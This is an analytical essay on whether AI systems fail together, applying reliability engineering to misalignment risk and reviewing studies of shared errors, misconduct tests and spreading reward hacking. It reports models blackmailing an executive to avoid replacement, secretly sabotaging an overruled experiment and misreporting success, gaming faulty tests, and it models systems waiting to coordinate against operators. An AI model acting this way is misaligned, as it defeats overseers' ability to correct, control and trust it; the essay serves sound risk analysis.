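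Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all of these programmers were students, and they limited their 1986 conclusion to the one problem they had tested. But experience didn't seem to protect against shared mistakes. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults that coincided with those of a student at the other university who had no professional experience. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents and found joint failures on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

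## How far current AI models fail together

The coding agents that worked from Knight and Leveson's specification failed together almost four times as often as independent programs would have. The *homogeneity thesis* is the much stronger claim that the advanced AI systems in use at any given time will either all be aligned to about the same degree or all be misaligned.

If that is right, the number of systems hardly matters, as the critics of building many different AGIs at once pointed out. A 10 percent chance that the systems are misaligned would mean a 10 percent risk whether the structure is series, parallel or k-out-of-n.

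### Why AI systems might be aligned or misaligned together

The argument is that training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and adapt them to new jobs. Most other organisations will rent or buy that model instead of training a rival. Some will compete anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, but they will copy methods that have already worked because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which may pass the older models' aims, good or bad, on to the newer ones. Less careful developers will eventually be able to afford a system like the first one, but by then the leading systems will be far more capable, so theirs will probably be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

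Aligned and misaligned systems would then rarely exist at the same time, so there would usually be no aligned system to stop the harmful ones. The outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

Critics accept that methods will be similar but doubt that aims will be. Developers fine-tune models (train them further on narrower material) for very different jobs, and a model's aims may depend on that later training. Defenders reply that this fine-tuning mostly determines which task a general model does, and that the model's aims come from the earlier training that all its versions share. One finding noted by Dung and Mai supports the critics. Models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code then misbehaved in many unrelated areas, so later training can evidently change a model's general behavior, at least for the worse.

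Another objection is that people who find a fault in the first advanced system can correct it in later ones, so alignment could vary over time even if it doesn't vary much at any one moment. Defenders answer that organisations often copy designs with known safety problems, and that people would find no fault to correct in a system able to hide its aims. One critic also expected systems to be about equally well aligned, but because people would work to make every one of them safe.

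Several experiments also provide some indirect evidence. Once neural networks were large enough, enlarging them further made the predictions from separate training runs more similar. But those experiments measured predictions on fairly simple tasks, and nobody knows how similar two networks would have to be to have the same aims.

### Agreement on wrong answers

No one can yet measure whether advanced systems share aims, but there are good data on how often current models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

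On Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they agreed 60 percent of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Agreement above the random rate is only weak evidence that models are related, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models could still choose the same one.

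Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. On HuggingFace, the increase was 5 points. This weakens the case for combining the best models from different companies to get independence. Part of the accuracy effect could come from faulty answer keys, because two excellent models will both give the right answer to a mislabelled question and both be marked wrong.

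Some links between models may also be hidden. A Google model and a model from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An analyst who sorted models by company would have counted them as separate designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with a parallel structure, in which an applicant gets no interview only if every firm turns them down. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none. Not all of these shared rejections are failures, since models that can recognise an unsuitable applicant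 ought to agree.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The leaderboard comparisons covered only questions that both models in a pair had missed. The reliability of a parallel structure depends on the *all-fail rate*, the share of cases in which every model in a pool is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for pools of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

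| Task | Questions that every model failed | All-fail rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (67 models) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics (67 models) | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Science, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |

The intervals are wide because all the models failed together on so few questions, but the rates are still far higher than independent failures would produce. If each of the 67 models had independently failed half of the mathematics problems, all 67 would have failed together on about one problem in 10²⁰.

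The best single model failed 16.4 percent of the problems in the first row, or about 54 of the 330. All 66 other models also failed the same 17 of those 54. Using the whole pool would therefore reduce failures only about threefold, even for someone who could always recognise a correct answer when at least one model gave it. In programming, the best model failed 11 problems, and every other model also failed the same 5 of those 11.

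These shares, 31 and 45 percent, are the data's closest equivalent to a beta factor and are well above the 0.5 to 10 percent in the IEC 61508 checklist. They apply only to the best model in each pool. Weaker models fail on more problems, so the whole pool shares a smaller portion of their failures.

Grading errors could account for some of this. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that marks correct answers wrong, can make a problem look like one that no model can solve. Elsewhere, Chen describes the first mathematics set as saturated, which normally means leading models solve nearly all of it, so a best score of 83.6 percent is suspiciously low. Since every model failed on only 17 problems, a few faulty ones would make a noticeable difference.

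The question format also strongly affects how often models fail together. When Chen removed the answer options from the science questions, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent, and all the models missed the same 10 of 79 questions. With the options included, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. A model guessing among four options has about a one in four chance of being right, so 52 models guessing independently would all miss only about one question in 3 million. The absence of shared failures on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that the models know different things. The free-response figure is also uncertain, because a panel of five AI models graded the answers and could have shared mistakes too.

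The homogeneity thesis rested partly on the prediction that most organisations would not build rival models. With 21 providers offering models in 2026, that prediction looks doubtful so far. The case for the thesis now rests more on developers copying one another's methods.

### Why data on pairs are not enough

Researchers usually report how strongly errors are correlated between pairs of AI models. Chen tested whether the all-fail rate can be predicted from these pairwise correlations, using a standard statistical model called the Gaussian copula. It gives each AI model a hidden score on each problem, and the AI model fails if its score is below a cutoff. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match the observed rate at which pairs fail together.

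The copula predicted an all-fail rate of 2.1 percent on the first mathematics set when every pair of models had the same correlation of 0.78, and 2.3 percent when each pair had its own. The measured rate was 5.2 percent, about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90 percent interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The same ratio was 3.1 for programming and 8.3 for the harder mathematics. Chen attributes most of the 8.3 to a lower correlation, which shrinks the prediction, and puts the comparable figure at 3.3.

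The method is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the analysis used the plain correlation between right and wrong answers instead of the correlation between hidden scores. This made the measured rate look 32 times too high, a discrepancy Chen now calls an artefact.

Pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the all-fail rate reliably, because the same correlations can go with very different rates, as in Li's two patterns for three components. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions. Each model gets 20 wrong, and each pair has 8 wrong in common. Let $t$ be the number that all three get wrong. Each pair shares $8 - t$ errors that the third model avoids, and each model makes $20 - 2(8 - t) - t = 4 + t$ errors alone. These counts are possible for any $t$ from 0 to 8.

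| Models that are wrong | Questions if t = 0 | Questions if t = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 56 |
| exactly one | 12 | 36 |
| exactly two | 24 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 8 |

The correlation between any two models is 0.25 in both columns. In one column, the models never all fail on the same question, but a majority vote would be wrong on 24 questions. In the other, they all fail on 8 percent of questions, and a majority vote would be wrong on only 8. The first population is therefore safer in parallel but more dangerous under majority rule. Chen proves that pairwise data never determine the all-fail rate for pools of three or more models.

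The error also tends to grow with the pool. When Chen drew random groups of models from the 67, the measured all-fail rate matched the prediction for groups of two, as it must, and the ratio of measured to predicted rate rose steadily to about 2.5 for the full pool. The beta-factor model would lead us to expect this. If there are some problems that every model fails, the true rate levels off at the frequency of those problems, while the copula's prediction keeps falling towards zero. For a population of thousands of AI systems, an estimate built from pairs could greatly overstate the reliability of a parallel structure.

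### Which differences between models help

Different models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model. In Chen's tests, separate answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy had an average of 0.42. Combining answers from three of the different models beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

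A model's provider is a poor guide to which models differ. In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder set of questions, the gap was smaller, at 0.40 against 0.38.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to compare them. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them together in less space than it would need for each separately. Where $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$ and $xy$ is the two texts joined, the distance is

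$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

They then scrambled the texts to estimate how much of this distance came only from how often each character appears, and removed that part. The remaining distance reflects how the models order their words and characters.

On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answer. After allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted whether models gave the same wrong answer (−0.019, interval −0.108 to 0.070), so two models can express different ideas and still make the same mistakes.

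The compression measure is far from a test of independence. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in ranks. On a scale where zero means chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more than expected by chance. The study also covers only pairs, which limits what it can show about larger populations.

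### Shared mistakes that look like confidence

The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar AI models all fail in the same way, the failure can look like successful cross-checking. This can mislead people, who often treat agreement between models as a sign that the answer is right.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined whether consistent answers are correct, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases. Of those consistent answers, 48 percent were wrong. If each running copy of the model is treated as a component, a vote among copies would have chosen the wrong answer by a wide margin in all of the cases where the consistent answer was wrong.

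Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Anthropic Claude models on 46 of the science questions. The expected figures below account for each model's tendency to favour some answer letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

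The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models missed the same 6 of the 46 questions. This is consistent with Chen's zero out of 130, because four models have far fewer chances than 52 models to get a question right.

Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and the numbers are small. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. On one question, the official answer was B and every model chose D.

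### From wrong answers to harmful aims

All of these measurements concern wrong answers, not harmful behavior. Two models with the same gaps in chemistry may have different aims. Models fail together on questions partly because some questions are hard for all of them, but they would turn harmful together for other reasons, such as a shared training method that rewards deception. The shares of 31 and 45 percent therefore can't serve as a beta factor for catastrophe, and the true value could be higher or lower. Better models will make fewer mistakes on tests but could still have faulty aims.

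A more relevant question is whether the methods that are supposed to keep models safe could all stop working in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. In one, people rate a model's outputs, in another, an AI does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

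- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn to fake good behaviour early in training.
- Narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, as it did with insecure code.
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be hardly easier than doing it.
- Models carry the wrong lessons from safety training into new situations.

If every developer relies on these techniques, any one of the five conditions could weaken safety training across the industry. Training methods would then be a coupling factor between models that share no code or data.

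Other combinations overlap less. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *representation engineering*, developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Only the last condition on the list clearly defeats both. In a fault tree where safety fails only if both techniques do, that condition would be a minimal cut set by itself. Every other route to failure would need at least two conditions. One of them would be early faking, which threatens representation engineering but which debate might expose.

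Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and attach no probabilities to the conditions. Some entries in their table are uncertain by their own account. For *iterated amplification*, in which people split hard tasks among weaker AIs, they list neither deception nor collusion as a problem in the table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

### The same misconduct test for several developers' models

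The most direct evidence comes from tests that tempt models from different developers to misbehave. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models in 2025. In the main scenario, a model manages email at a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to replace it that day with a model that has opposing goals, and that the executive is having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to protect its goals.

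| Model | Developer | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% |

The researchers concluded that such consistency pointed to "a more fundamental risk" than one company's approach (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The table only partly supports this. Some models from five developers had high rates, but rates among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ranged from low to very high, so something other than the developer made a large difference. Even Llama 4 Maverick reached 12 percent after a small change to the prompt.

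The situation acted as a common cause. When nothing threatened the model and its goals didn't conflict with the company's, none of the models misbehaved. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that the first five models in the table all face a situation like the one tested, and that they never resort to blackmail otherwise. The probability that all five resort to blackmail in the same year is then 0.01 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.79, or 0.46 percent. If each model met the situation independently, the probability would be about 1 in 20 billion. A shared situation would, however, lower the chance that at least one model resorts to blackmail, from 4.2 percent to 1 percent. In practice, a threat of replacement would usually reach one deployment at a time, which is closer to the independent case. A new law that restricted all AI systems might be closer to the shared one.

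*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent tests. In one scenario, a model works as a research assistant at a fictional AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment that would change how a model reports on itself. Its managers have overruled it. Twelve models from six developers each went through the scenario 20 times.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and then reported a success. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. But ten of the twelve models openly interfered, each in 5 to 13 of its 20 runs, by blocking or altering the experiment without permission and telling the team about it.

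How closely models fail together depends on which behaviour counts as failure. Most of these models often failed in the same situation if any unauthorised action counts, but almost all the failures came from one model if only secret sabotage counts. Under the narrower definition, the results are evidence against the homogeneity thesis for current models, though the thesis concerns more advanced ones.

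Even the stricter comparison is hard to interpret. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying it on certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have led other models to sabotage. They warn against using the rates to rank models. Twenty runs without sabotage are also consistent with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 runs, more than any other model's did, so the model may behave differently in real use.

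A single scenario can show that several models are capable of the same misconduct, but not how often they would fail together. To measure that, researchers would need to test every model in many different situations and count those in which all of them misbehave, as Chen did with mathematics problems. *From 8B to Frontier* describes a step in this direction, with tests of 22 models from nine developers that cover three kinds of harm (blackmail, espionage and murder) and five sets of instructions. The resulting 15 combinations are too few to estimate how often all the models fail together if such failures are rare. Testing one model at a time also misses misconduct that spreads from one agent to another.

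### What happens outside the laboratory

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no case of this kind of misconduct in real use. By 2026, Lynch and colleagues cited one that came close. After the volunteer maintainer of a free software project rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. But this was a single act by one agent, so it doesn't show how many others would have done the same.

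The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents may fail together if they use the same underlying model or the same tools, but adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Studies published later that year by Chen, Ding, and Tieman and Markou tested models on set questions and prompts, so evidence from deployed systems is still thin.

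## When one system's failure changes the others

AI systems can interact as well as share causes of failure, so one system's failure can change the chance that others fail. The chance may rise if the others have more work to do or copy its behavior. It may fall if people notice the first failure and repair or shut down the rest.

### Survivors under more strain

Engineers call a system *load-sharing* if its working parts divide a load, so that each carries more after another fails. Kvam and Peña (2003), in *Estimating Load-Sharing Properties in a Dynamic Reliability System*, trace the idea to a 1945 model of yarn, in which the strain on the remaining fibres grows as others break. They also describe a set of four to eight valves that keep cooling water moving around a nuclear reactor. If one or two valves fail, the water pressure rises and the rest become more likely to fail, so the backups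 add less safety than they would if the valves failed independently. AI guards that check other systems' output could also share a load. If ten guards divide the work and one drops out, each of the other nine has 11 percent more to check and may miss more.

Suppose each of n components fails at a constant rate λ at first, and at the rate $\gamma_j\lambda$ once j components have failed. There are then n − j components left, so the average wait for the next failure is $1/[(n-j)\gamma_j\lambda]$. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability demonstration test for load-sharing systems with exponential and Weibull components*, add up these waits to get the average life of a whole system. Stopping the sum early gives the average time to the k-th failure:

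$$E[T_k] = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{(n-j)\,\gamma_j\,\lambda}, \qquad \gamma_0 = 1.$$

If every $\gamma_j$ is 1, the components are independent. If the total load is constant and the survivors divide it equally, then $\gamma_j = n/(n-j)$ and the average time is $k/(n\lambda)$. The table compares these cases with a harsher one for ten components that each start with a failure rate of 0.01 per year.

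| Failure rate of each survivor | Average time to 1st failure | To 5th | To 10th | Chance of five failures in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never changes | 10 years | 65 years | 293 years | 1 in 42 million |
| rises as survivors divide a constant load | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1 in 13 million |
| doubles after each failure | 10 years | 21.5 years | 23 years | 1 in 55,000 |

The first failure takes ten years on average in every row, so the time to the first failure can't be used to predict what will follow. In the last row, the final five failures take less than two years in total, and raising the threshold k from five to ten would add almost no time. Average times also leave out much of the danger. From the first row to the last, the average time to the fifth failure falls threefold, but the chance of five failures within a year rises nearly 800-fold.

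Mies and Bedbur (2019), in *Exact Semiparametric Inference and Model Selection for Load-Sharing Systems*, devised tests for whether the survivors' failure rates change after a part fails. One of their simulations uses data from ten separate four-part systems, each observed until every part has failed. Nobody could collect such data on the world's AI systems, because there is only one population of them.

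### A simple cascade

Now suppose that each of ten AI systems turns harmful by itself with probability q = 0.01 within a year. If at least one does, each of the others turns harmful with probability r. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, describes a model of this kind for companies that default on their debts. The probability of reaching the threshold is

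$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i} \cdot P(\text{at least } k-i \text{ of the other } n-i \text{ follow}).$$

If catastrophe requires five harmful systems and r is 0.3, nearly all the risk comes from the first term, in which exactly one system turns harmful by itself. That happens with probability 9.1 percent, and at least four of the other nine then follow with probability 27 percent, so the first term is 2.5 percent. The remaining terms bring the total to 2.7 percent. Without the cascade, the risk would be 1 in 41 million.

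In this model, systems that follow the first ones don't set off any more. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, removed that limit in a model of electricity blackouts. Every component starts with a random load between 0 and 1 and fails if its load exceeds 1. A disturbance adds q to every load, and each failure, early or late, then adds p to the load on all the others. For i below n,

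$$P(\text{exactly } i \text{ fail}) = \binom{n}{i}\, q\,(q+ip)^{i-1}(1-q-ip)^{n-i},$$

where the last bracket counts as zero if it is negative. All n fail with whatever probability is left over.

| Effect of a failure on each other system (r or p) | Risk if only the first failures spread | Risk if every failure spreads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 41 million |
| 5% | 0.009% | 0.50% |
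| 10% | 0.094% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 9.2% |

The risk can't exceed 9.6 percent, the chance that at least one system turns harmful by itself. A series structure has this same risk with or without a cascade, because the first failure already causes the catastrophe. A strong enough cascade makes a threshold of five almost as dangerous as a threshold of one.

Cascades also raise each system's overall chance of turning harmful, to 3.6 percent in the first model with r = 0.3, but that explains little of the increase in risk. Ten independent systems with that same chance would reach five failures about 0.0013 percent of the time. The cascade reaches five failures some 2,000 times as often because its failures tend to occur together.

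Adding systems can make cascades worse even if no system becomes less reliable. If a failure has probability p of directly causing any given other system to fail, one failure in a population of n systems directly causes about np others. Cascades tend to die out if np is well below one, and can spread through the whole population if it is above one. With p at 2 percent, np is 0.2 for ten systems and 2 for a hundred. This assumes that every system can affect every other. If each affects only a few neighbours, the number of failures that one failure directly causes need not grow with the population.

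Yearly totals are a poor way to detect a cascade, because a common cause can also make failures cluster in the same years. Mori tried to separate the two using 104 years of corporate default counts from the rating agency Moody's. Once the model allowed for good and bad years, adding contagion in which a single default endangers every company improved the fit almost not at all. Adding contagion that grew with each default still improved it, clearly for risky companies and only weakly for safe ones. AI incident counts cover far fewer years. The distinction matters for prevention because cutting the links between systems stops a cascade but does not remove a fault they all share.

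### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experimenters can get an answer sooner by planting a failure and watching what follows. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions banned code written to suit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

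With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, 94 percent when they saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 4 percent when they saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Two more cheats added only 8 and 10 points respectively, so these two AI models behaved more like the first cascade model, in which one failure causes most of the harm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

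If a team of ten all read the same record, the first cascade model, with inputs of 4 and 94 percent, gives a 33.5 percent chance that at least five would cheat. If they worked independently, the chance would be 0.002 percent.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That gap probably overstates the contagion, because most of the first agents to cheat can't have copied the planted one. It had only six neighbours, but 11 percent of agents, or about 21 per network, cheated in the first round after it did. Some may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. Cheating also depended on the problem,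 since none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second one.

Copying a banned shortcut is very different from joining in a catastrophe. Agents often said they cheated because a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so they may have taken acceptance as permission, and a check is unlikely to approve an attack on people. But after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one still cheated, perhaps because it was the only code they could see that passed. A successful attack could also show other systems a method that works, but these experiments didn't test whether they would use it. The experiments are still a good reason to distrust a q measured on one agent at a time, because the same model with the same rules behaved very differently among other agents.

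A developer also can't assume that its own models are immune. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating passed from small open models to much stronger ones from other companies. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the reverse of the ranking in Vaid's study. They also derived a propagation factor, which works like np above. Cheating dies out along a chain of agents if the factor is below one and grows if it is above one. Honest solutions lower the factor by diluting the cheats, so cheating persisted mainly on hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce.

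Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, bad behaviour seems to have spread across a swarm of agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have mostly encouraged agents that had already started.

### Systems that wait for one another

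An AI system with aims of its own might hold back until it expects enough others to act with it, since an attempt that falls short of the threshold achieves nothing and exposes the system. A worn valve, by contrast, fails whether or not other valves are about to fail. The closest engineering model is one by Watts, described by Dobson and colleagues, in which a part fails once a large enough fraction of its neighbours have failed. Watts's parts react to failures that have already happened, so somebody could see the cascade begin, whereas systems that react to what they expect could all act at once.

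Suppose each of ten AI systems has an independent 30 percent chance of being willing to turn on its operators, and an attempt succeeds only if at least five take part. If each willing system acted regardless of the others, people would see at least one failure 97 percent of the time. If willing systems could instead recognise one another and acted only when there were at least five of them, there would be a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe and an 85 percent chance that nothing happened. An observer counting failures would see none even if four systems were willing.

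A record without failures would also be a poor guide to what happens after a change. Suppose the ten systems have shown no failures, and people then give them more power, so that four willing systems are enough to succeed instead of five. The chance that exactly four are willing, and so can now succeed, is 24 percent. If people instead add an eleventh system of the same kind and keep the threshold at five, the chance that it completes a group of five is 7 percent.

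Real systems would probably know much less about one another, which is one reason sceptics expect coordination to be hard. A willing system that overestimated its support would act too early and expose itself, while one that underestimated it might never act. Operators could add to the mistrust by having test systems pose as allies. But if a failure became public, the willing systems would learn that they weren't alone.

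### When the first failure protects the rest

Early failures can also make the remaining systems safer. Kvam and Peña's model allows for this, because conditions can become either harsher or milder after a failure. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the failure rate of each remaining system, the average time to the fifth failure in the first table would be 463 years instead of 65.

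Whether people can respond in time depends on how fast failures follow one another. In the worst case in that table, the failure rate doubles with each failure. If people respond to the first failure by shutting down every other system, and the shutdown takes a month on average (varying randomly, as the failure times do), about 1 in 800,000 first failures is followed by four more before the shutdown is complete. If the shutdown takes a year on average, about 1 in 150 is. Copying between agents can happen within a single round of work, which would leave people much less time than a month.

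Vaid's experiments suggest that an early response works best for agents too. When the record didn't mark a teammate's cheat as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the rate from 96 to 68 percent.

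All of this depends on somebody noticing the first failure, which a system that turns harmful may hide. A shutdown could also provoke the systems still running. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the threat of replacement helped lead models to misbehave, so a system that saw others being switched off might act sooner. Operators could reduce that danger by stopping all the systems at once, if nothing essential, including the guards, depends on them.
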